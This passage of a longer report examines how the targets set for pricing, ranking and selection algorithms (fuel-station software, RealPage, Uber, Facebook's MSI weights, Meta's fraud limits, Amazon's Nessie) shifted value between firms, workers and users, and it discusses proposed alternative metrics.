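For each sign, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were starting to promote the software.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because an ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, as a sign of whether its headquarters was encouraging adoption, for example with subsidies. Headquarters' decision shouldn't depend on who manages a particular station. They found with this method that adoption raised margins by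 about 15 per cent.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby, which suggests that the increase came from weaker competition. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and they were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. If a station buys fuel at €1.30 a litre and sells it at €1.40, an increase of that size adds almost 4 cents to the price, or about 3 per cent.

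The speed of response may explain why both stations in a two-station market have to adopt. Suppose each earns €20 an hour when both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns €30 an hour until its rival matches the cut, and both then earn €16 an hour for the rest of a 12-hour day. If the rival takes 6 hours to respond, undercutting earns €276 over the day, compared with €240 for keeping the price high. If the rival takes 1 hour, undercutting earns only €206. Undercutting is less profitable than keeping the price high if the rival responds in less than about 3.4 hours.

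When only one station has the software, its slower rival gains nothing by undercutting it, but the station with the software can profit by undercutting the rival. High prices are therefore stable only when both respond quickly. The pricing data fit this account, because after all the stations in a market adopted the software, each became more likely to immediately match a competitor's price cut but no more likely to match an increase. In the 2021 working paper version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as one might expect if the programs learned slowly, like those in simulated markets.

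One remaining explanation is that a brand that bought the software may also have told its stations to stop undercutting rivals, which would raise margins only where there were rivals. The working paper offers some evidence against this. Its estimates were similar or somewhat larger when the analysis used local broadband quality instead of the brand's decision, since the software needs a fast connection.

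It is also unclear whether competing stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) names one vendor, a2i Systems, whose product German stations widely adopted. Two stations with the same vendor might coordinate through a shared program, whereas two with different vendors would have to learn separately to avoid price cuts. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software to find out which is happening.

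The only source for the software's target is its vendors, who say that it seeks to maximise profit. They disclose little about how it does so, including the time horizon it uses. This gap is important because Keppo and colleagues found that shortening the agents' time horizon in simulated markets removed the whole price increase.

### Rents set by software

Landlords in the United States often hire management companies to run their buildings, and many of these companies use software that recommends a rent for each flat. The Justice Department sued the largest supplier, RealPage, in 2024 and settled the case in November 2025. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They identified users of the software from conference surveys, press releases and social media, and estimated that about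 a quarter of the buildings in their data used it by 2019.

The software could affect rents in two ways. It might help a landlord respond faster when demand changes, or it might set rents to maximise the combined profits of all the landlords who use it. The two make different predictions about how users' buildings should compare with others in the same market:

| | Recession | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
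| Faster response | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
| Coordination | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
| What Calder-Wang and Kim found | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |

The results for the 2008–2010 recession support the explanation that users respond faster, and tenants in these buildings benefited from this at the time. Both explanations predict the same results for the recovery, so evidence from that period can't distinguish between them. Users' buildings tend to be newer and more luxurious, and rents for such flats might rise and fall more with the economy anyway. Calder-Wang and Kim allowed for this by comparing buildings of similar quality in the same area.

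Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that rents were higher and occupancy lower where more buildings used the same software. If the software only sped up responses, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction as more buildings used it. Unusually strong local demand could explain the higher rents but not the lower occupancy. Higher running costs could explain both, so they also tested the two explanations with a model of how renters choose homes.

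In the model, a building's target is its own profit plus τ times the profits of other buildings that use the same software. τ has the same form as the weight w on the other player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, except that giving weight to a rival's profit now harms a third party, the tenant. When τ is 0, a household that moves to another user's building counts only as a lost customer. When τ is 1, the other building's profit from that household counts in full, so raising the rent reduces the target by less.

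Each value of τ implies a profit margin for every building, and subtracting that margin from the rent gives the building's implied running costs. If the value is right, unexplained differences in cost shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, because nearby buildings affect what a landlord can charge but not what it costs to run a building. For 2009 to 2017, a τ of 1 fit the data better than 0 among users of RealPage (with a test score of 2.93) and users of its main rival, Lease Rent Options (2.67). Scores above 1.96 are statistically significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products, as one would expect if any coordination came from the software.

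Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019. Across the 4.2 million flats affected, that is $1.26 billion a year, although the paper puts the annual figure at about $1.5 billion. Their conference slides give $53 a month instead. In the paper, the $53 estimate is for a case in which RealPage, which bought Lease Rent Options in December 2017, eventually coordinates all the customers of both products. For 2018 and 2019, the test couldn't clearly distinguish full coordination from none.

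The effect may be modest because 79 per cent of households that leave one of these buildings over the rent move to a rental outside the dataset, so coordinating landlords recover few of the tenants they lose. According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, what landlords could gain by coordinating is also limited because apartment buildings are usually nearly full and can't take many tenants who leave a rival.

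*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a government estimate by the Council of Economic Advisers, also tries to isolate the cost of coordination, but it isn't an independent check on Calder-Wang and Kim's study. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that the council took its measures of renters' sensitivity to price from the 2024 version of that study. In that version, a 1 per cent rent increase reduced demand for a typical building by 4.79 per cent. In the 2026 version the figure is 3.26 per cent, so the council's estimate uses measures that have since changed considerably.

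The target of RealPage's software is only inferred. RealPage says its software uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. It isn't publicly known whether the software uses the sensitivity that one building faces, which would mean a target of individual profit, or the much lower sensitivity that all users face together, which would mean a target of joint profit.

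Rents could look coordinated even if each building's program is set to maximise only that building's profit. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that a program with a poor statistical method may underestimate how many tenants a rent increase will drive away, and recommend too high a rent. Shared data might also change rents without any coordination, because landlords would know more about demand. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for telling these effects apart. Changing the software's target would not correct a faulty estimate or remove an effect of shared data.

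### Uber drivers' pay

Uber used to charge UK passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20 per cent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip.

Uber may have wanted as much income as possible from each trip under both systems. But when its share was fixed at 25 per cent, it could earn an extra £1 only by raising the fare by £4, and £3 of that went to the driver. Now it can earn the extra £1 by raising the fare or by cutting the driver's pay. Removing a limit can therefore put a company's interests in conflict with its workers' interests, even if its goal stays the same.

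Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers. The drivers had used their legal right to request their data from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that represents gig workers. After inflation, hourly pay compares like this:

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
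| Including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only when driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits, not from lower pay while driving. Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting time, so having too many on the road costs it very little and gets passengers a car sooner. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

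Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company has said, yet Uber's income per hour of driving rose. Both can be true because Uber takes a larger share of expensive fares. Suppose a driver has one trip at £10 and one at £30. With a fixed share of 25 per cent, Uber keeps £10 in total and the driver gets £30. If Uber takes 10 per cent of the first fare and 40 per cent of the second, the average of the two shares is still 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £13 and the driver gets £27.

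In the real data, Uber's income per hour after paying the driver rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70. Fares were missing from the records for the year before dynamic pricing, so the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022. That period includes the pandemic, which makes the comparison less reliable. Binns and colleagues also describe no inflation adjustment for this figure, so rising prices may account for some of the increase.

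Dynamic pricing also made drivers' experience less useful for a time. A statistical model trained on 2022 trips could not predict pay in 2023 at all. But a model trained on 2023 trips predicted pay in 2024 about as well as similar models had in earlier years, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting times. Drivers told them many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The 258 volunteers are a tiny share of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had problems. If Uber published the date on which each city switched to dynamic pricing, researchers could compare cities that had switched with those that hadn't yet.

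Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm*, which relays a Guardian report, includes part of Uber's reply, in which the company said it was proud that thousands of drivers "continue to make the positive choice to work on Uber". That suggests drivers prefer Uber to their alternatives, so there may be no extraction if the benchmark is not dealing with Uber at all. It doesn't show whether they earn less than under the old system.

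Nobody outside Uber knows the target of its pricing system. Uber's chief executive told investors that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This describes what the system does but not which measure it is designed to increase.

### Instacart's price tests

In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two American advocacy organisations, published an investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. They had asked 437 volunteers in four cities to look up the same goods from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the highest price was sometimes 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from random tests and did not depend on shoppers' personal data. Later that month, after public criticism, it ended the tests.

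These tests were real experiments, but Instacart and the retailers had the results. The volunteers could see prices but not how many people bought at each one. The investigation shows that people paid different amounts for the same goods, but not that shoppers as a group paid more. If half pay 50 cents more and half pay 50 cents less, the average price doesn't change during the test.

The larger effect on shoppers comes after a price test, when the retailer chooses which price to keep. A retailer that wants the highest profit might keep the higher price, while one trying to win customers from a competitor might keep the lower. The target that guides this choice is not public. The tests ended soon after they became widely known, so outsiders could not measure their long-run effect.

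### Walmart's automated negotiations

Walmart has too many suppliers for its staff to negotiate with all of them, so many small suppliers used to get standard terms. The company now uses negotiating software from Pactum for small contracts. Liang and Xu report that the software covers thousands of suppliers, although their source for this is Pactum's website.

The main account of the results is *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), a Harvard Business Review article by two academics and two Walmart executives. It describes a pilot in Canada in which the software reached agreement with 64 per cent of 89 suppliers. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on average and got longer to pay its bills. Suppliers could ask for something in return, such as longer notice before Walmart ended a contract. Of the suppliers, 83 per cent found the system easy to use.

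This kind of exchange can benefit both sides. If longer notice is worth $500 to a supplier and costs Walmart $100, trading it for a $300 discount leaves each side $200 better off. Standard terms would miss that gain. But the article doesn't measure suppliers' profits, and its evidence that they benefited is mainly their agreement and their opinion of the system. A small supplier might accept a worse deal because it fears losing a large customer.

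There was also no control group of suppliers who negotiated with a person or kept their old terms. The software's target is partly known. Walmart wanted savings and better payment terms, but it is not public how the software weighed these against what it offered suppliers.

### Choosing patients for extra care

An older study shows most clearly what happens when only the target changes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. The help was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Here the researchers knew the target for certain.

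Cost is a reasonable proxy for illness if equally ill people get equal care. In the records of one large hospital, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. At the score at which patients were automatically referred to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

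Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models on the same patients and information, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows the share of Black patients among the top-scoring 3 per cent.

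| What the model predicted | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Everything else was the same, so the change of target must have caused these differences. No study of prices or pay in this section can support such a direct conclusion.

It is less clear that the original system extracted value from anyone. Sicker patients lost places to healthier ones, but the hospital didn't necessarily gain, and may have failed to direct help where it would do the most good. This looks more like the proxy failures in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model than like a landlord raising rents. However, a hospital that mainly wanted to reduce its spending would have had a reason to keep the cost target.

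The software's maker worked with the researchers to test another version, which predicted a combination of health and cost, on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84 per cent. These tests measured whom the software would select, but not whether the patients selected by the new version became healthier.

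## What company records show about how targets are chosen

Researchers could only infer what RealPage's and Uber's software maximises. At a few other firms, leaks and lawsuits have made public internal documents in which staff wrote about their systems' targets.

| Subject of the papers | How they became public | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking weights | Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed them to US regulators and Congress, and journalists obtained copies in 2021 | Leaked; Facebook has confirmed some details but disputes the conclusions |
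| Meta's limits on fighting fraud | Reuters saw them and reported on them in late 2025 | Untested in court; Meta says they give a selective picture |
| Amazon's "Project Nessie" | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, quoted them in a 2023 lawsuit | Alleged; trial due in March 2027 |
| Time-spent goals at Meta and YouTube | A plaintiff's lawyer showed them to jurors in Los Angeles in 2026 | Shown in court; executives dispute their meaning |

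### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and posts about their own lives had been declining for years. Staff feared that people might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on the leaked papers. One data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content contributed.

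Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri, the head of its News Feed, promised more posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. The company also wanted to reverse a fall in activity, but it publicised this reason less. The two aims were partly compatible. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

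The new metric, called meaningful social interactions or MSI, gave points for each interaction. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report, gives these values from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

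Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. It could multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz list slightly different values for event replies.

Facebook staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly measured how much each reaction encouraged people to keep posting, which is different from how much readers valued the post. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told CNN that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.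 Facebook replied that it had done significant research and had run three tests before the launch.

People in the survey cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the weights gave more importance to type. Points varied thirtyfold by type but only about threefold by relationship, assuming that friends' interactions counted in full. A long comment from a stranger was worth 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends, and an insult earned as many points as a compliment.

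### What Facebook's staff found

After the change, comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved, as the company needed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note that Metz describes, people spent more time looking at their feeds. Both could be true if users spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

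Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, which gave him a reason to complain, but Facebook's own analysis supported part of what he said. A researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and websites. This was a correlation, so upsetting news could have caused both the negative comments and the clicks.

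Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. These are the parties' own explanations, and they have a reason to blame Facebook rather than admit to a choice. But their account fits Immorlica and colleagues' model, in which creators invest in whatever the ranking rewards.

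The papers also contain a long argument about the "angry" emoji, which Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, describe in the Washington Post. In 2019, data scientists found angry reactions much more often on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for some emojis that year, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that caution had won, because Facebook preferred not to distinguish between emotions. The weights changed as follows:

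| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Every emoji reaction counts as 5 likes |
| 2018 | Every emoji reaction cut to 4 |
| 2020 | Every emoji reaction cut to 1.5 |
| September 2020 | "Angry" cut to 0; "love" and "sad" raised to 2; single-character comments, previously worth 15, no longer count |
| January 2021 | Live video, previously worth up to 600, capped at 60 after the Capitol riot |

After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. Their activity on Facebook didn't change, perhaps partly because the emoji was rare. People clicked it about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at a weight of 4, it would have produced less than 3 per cent as many points as likes did.

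Other fixes appeared to involve greater tradeoffs. The formula also raised a post's score when people further along a chain of reshares were predicted to comment on it or share it. In early tests, lowering this boost for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. She recorded Zuckerberg's answer as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," which meant that a fix could be rejected for lowering the metric that had helped to create the problem.

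Even approved limits could fail because of how they adjusted the score. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. Most posts scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after halving.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company has a team to find and reduce such abuse.

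### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also set a financial limit on its anti-fraud work, according to articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake.

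The team's target was therefore to reduce fraud as far as possible without losing more revenue than the limit allowed. Users' losses counted only until the team reached that limit, after which no further harm to users could justify losing more revenue.

Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with higher legal risk alone. If nobody else had bought the space, the team could have removed less than 4 per cent of these before reaching the 0.15 per cent limit. But Meta sells space by auction, so another bidder would usually replace a blocked scammer and reduce the loss. This might explain how Meta could plan to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. Stone, speaking for Meta, offers a different explanation, which is that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection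 and was not a hard limit.

A second rule also put income first. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Suppose the company weighs the harm of missing a fraudster, H, against the cost of banning an honest customer, C. Banning is better when:

probability of fraud × H > (1 − probability of fraud) × C

A 95 per cent threshold is right only if C is 19 times H. Banning an honest business does real harm, but the ratio could be that high only if H left out most of what victims lose.

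Likely scammers below the threshold had to pay more to win an auction. This made fraud less profitable, but Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement it still sold. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests the higher price deterred some fraud.

In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had bought $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. When asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of these accounts, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million, but wanted to check first that colleagues in charge of advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

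A more successful effort also ended early. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned advertisements from 19 to 9 per cent of the company's Chinese revenue. According to a document, the team then had to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

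Meta says its 10.1 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because the figure included many legitimate advertisements, but it declined to give Reuters a corrected one. It also says that user reports of scam advertisements fell by 58 per cent in 18 months. Someone who loses savings to a scam is worse off than if they had never seen the advertisement, so this is extraction even by the most lenient benchmark. The scammer takes most of the money, and Meta earns the advertising fee.

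### Amazon's Project Nessie

Amazon had a pricing program called Nessie whose sole purpose, the FTC (2023) alleges, was to raise prices. According to the complaint, Amazon found in the early 2010s that many rivals' pricing programs copied its prices, even when it raised them. Nessie predicted when the cheapest rival seller of a product would follow an increase, and Amazon raised its prices on those products. If the rivals followed, Amazon kept the higher price.

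Amazon allegedly considered a price increase worth the risk if rivals followed at least 20 per cent of the time. To break even at that rate, Amazon must have earned at least four times as much from an increase that rivals followed as it lost on one they didn't. In the earlier section's simulated markets, both sellers had to learn to keep prices high, but in the FTC's account only Amazon had to plan ahead, because its rivals were already copying its prices.

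The FTC says that Nessie reduced Amazon's sales but added $334 million to its profit in 2018, and over $1 billion from 2016 to 2018, by Amazon's calculations. To see how sales can fall while profit rises, suppose Amazon buys toys for $15 each and sells 100 of them at $20. If it raises the price to $22 and sells 90, revenue falls from $2,000 to $1,980, but profit rises from $500 to $630. The remaining buyers pay $180 more in total, so the $130 of extra profit understates what shoppers lose.

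That calculation uses the old price as its benchmark, which Amazon disputes. Its spokesman told Insurance Journal (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, and that it was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. If so, the old prices might not have lasted, but the FTC alleges that Amazon was already making a profit on these products. Cost records could help settle this part of the dispute.

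Amazon allegedly switched Nessie off during the holiday season and its Prime Day sales, when media attention was greatest, and then ran it more widely to recover the lost profit. In 2017 it also allegedly extended Nessie to help close a projected $450 million gap in operating profit. If this is true, how widely Amazon used the program depended on who might notice and how much profit the company needed that year. Amazon says it stopped using Nessie several years ago. The FTC says Amazon paused it in 2019, and that a senior executive asked in January 2022 about turning on "[o]ur old friend Nessie".

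No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In March 2025 a judge permanently dismissed related claims under New Jersey and Pennsylvania law, according to Law360, but the FTC's claim remained. In October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to remove that claim too (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). In late November the two sides were still arguing over what the trial should cover (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027 before a judge, without a jury.

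### Goals for time spent

The Los Angeles trial concerned a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising users' time spent by 12 per cent in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that other documents included goals for the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years earlier.

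He didn't deny that such goals had existed. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" until some time in 2017, when Meta moved to other metrics (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That is also when Facebook adopted MSI.

The dispute was mainly about later years. A 2022 document listed "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had also written that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok on time spent, according to KQ2. Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors, and denied trying to maximise it. A milestone could be only a forecast, but it works as a goal if bonuses, promotions or permission to launch a feature depend on reaching it.

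YouTube set an internal "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion viewing hours a day by 2016. The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* reports that Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, testified that YouTube is designed to give people value, not to maximise viewing time. The jury found YouTube and its co-defendant negligent, but the verdict doesn't establish what their ranking formulas maximised. Both companies are appealing.

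### Which number wins

At Facebook and Meta, safety staff could propose changes, but people responsible for growth or revenue could block them. An internal post about one Facebook test listed misinformation and inflammatory content among the results to measure, alongside "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". But harm didn't carry equal weight in decisions, since in the cases above a loss in the growth metric could stop a change that reduced harm.

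Facebook responded faster to falling use than to evidence of harm. In April 2018 it found that ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a different balance that included more video. Staff linked angry reactions to harmful content in 2019, but Facebook kept giving those reactions some weight in ranking until September 2020.

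One likely reason is that an A/B test can detect a fall in comments within weeks and trace it to a particular change. Harm to politics or to a scam victim appears later, often outside the platform, and has many possible causes. A manager who approves a safety measure therefore has to explain a visible loss, while the benefit is hard to credit to anyone. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards only what it can measure.

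Facebook expected people to spend less time on the site when it introduced MSI, so it was giving up some short-term gains. But it did so to increase commenting and posting, which it could also measure and which its leaders thought the company needed to survive.

Companies can also take users' losses into account once those losses would cost the company money. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, and decided to verify them only where the law required it. When Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profits there, and Meta complied.

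### How far the papers can be trusted as a sample

These papers became public because someone thought they mattered, usually because they were damaging. Haugen chose what to copy, Lanier chose what to show the jury, and the FTC chose which sentences to quote. Many of the writers worked on safety teams, whose job was to look for harm. An employee's memo may describe a proposal or a personal opinion that managers never adopted. Gizmodo, which published some of the Facebook papers, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented".

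Some damaging documents may also be missing. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff before her trial, and that YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before a second trial. Settlements like these mean fewer documents come out in court. The FTC accuses Amazon executives of using disappearing messages on the app Signal to destroy evidence. Amazon says there is no evidence they discussed the disputed practices on Signal, according to The Hindu's *Amazon fights FTC probe of data safeguards in antitrust lawsuit*.

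The selection of documents matters less for some claims than for others. The formula gave the angry emoji a weight of 5 regardless of how the document came out, and Facebook confirmed that the weight was later zero. The papers can also show that a chief executive once put a growth metric ahead of a safety measure, but not the frequency of such decisions, because nobody outside Meta has a list of the safety measures it approved even though they hurt growth. To estimate how often it happens, a regulator or court would need a record of every ranking change proposed over some period, including undisputed ones, with its measured effects on growth and harm and the final decision.

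## Alternative targets that have been proposed and tested

At Facebook, people responsible for growth could block a fix for false content because it lowered the metric they were judged on. Most of the proposed alternatives change the metric. Some add a term to a feed's ranking score, and others give an agent a target that includes the other party's gain.

### Predicted survey answers

The smallest change is to add a predicted survey answer to the weighted sum that ranks posts in a feed. The platform asks a few users about a few posts, and a model trained on their answers predicts what everyone else would say. Facebook has asked whether a post is "good for the world", while YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day. A platform can use ratings of a whole day to detect that a feed is getting worse, but not to identify which post is responsible.

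Survey answers can help show whether users are interested in content or just find it hard to stop, which visit lengths alone can't show. But ranking content by those answers can have side effects. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, users saw less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side.

A survey's influence on a post's score depends on how much the predicted answers differ between posts, as well as on the survey's weight. Suppose predicted comment probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a weight of 15, while predicted survey answers have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a weight of 20. A typical difference between posts then moves the score by 0.75 through comments but only 0.40 through the survey. A platform could in good faith give the survey a large weight and still leave it with little influence, because predictions trained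 on few answers tend to cluster around the average.

A platform could also mislead outsiders through its choice of units. If it measures viewing time in seconds instead of minutes, it can divide the weight on viewing time by sixty without changing how posts are ranked. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to adjust the weights they publish for how much each prediction varies.

### Content that users merely tolerate

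Another approach corrects the engagement data before the feed learns from it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines "tolerance" as opening an item out of curiosity, realising it isn't interesting and carrying on anyway. Its surveys of 6,644 people and then another 3,864 found that tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration.

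Recommenders usually learn from a label of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The alternative treats signs of tolerance, such as watching only a little of a video, as weak evidence for or against interest. Suppose a tolerated click counts as 0.2, and the platform shows each of two videos to 100 people:

| | Clicks | Of which tolerated | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 30 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
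| Video B | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.184 |

The ordinary score favours A and the corrected score favours B.

Zou and colleagues tested this kind of relabelling on a video platform with millions of users. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67 per cent, the best of several results. The gain is small, but it suggests that an owner can make this change without losing users. It is weaker evidence that users benefited because, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

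The labels can also be wrong. A viewer may leave a video after ten seconds because it had already answered her question, and a shopper who clicks without buying may have learned something useful. Creators could also delay the interesting part of a video until viewers have watched long enough to count as interested.

### Long-term value and year-long holdouts

A change that makes a feed better over a year may reduce viewing in its first weeks, so a team that runs only short tests will reject it. Moehring and colleagues' *Better Feeds* proposals would require platforms to measure the longer effect. Each year, a platform would freeze its design for a representative group of users while it went on changing the product for everyone else. It would then compare the two groups on:

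- the share of people still using the platform daily after 1, 6 and 12 months
- answers to surveys about good and bad experiences
- measures of wider harms or benefits, such as well-being and conflict

The frozen group would still receive changes meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts. The platform would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check them.

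The experiment doesn't have to be large. If about 80 per cent of users are still active after a year, a frozen group of roughly 12,500 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point from the rest. But a representative group of that size would include only 125 of the heaviest 1 per cent of users, which is too few to detect most harms to them. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to include a disproportionate number of heavy users and of other groups at particular risk, such as minors.

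A platform could cheat by no longer retraining the models that choose posts for the frozen group. Those users' feeds would get worse, and the updated version would look better by comparison. The auditor would need to inspect both systems to catch this.

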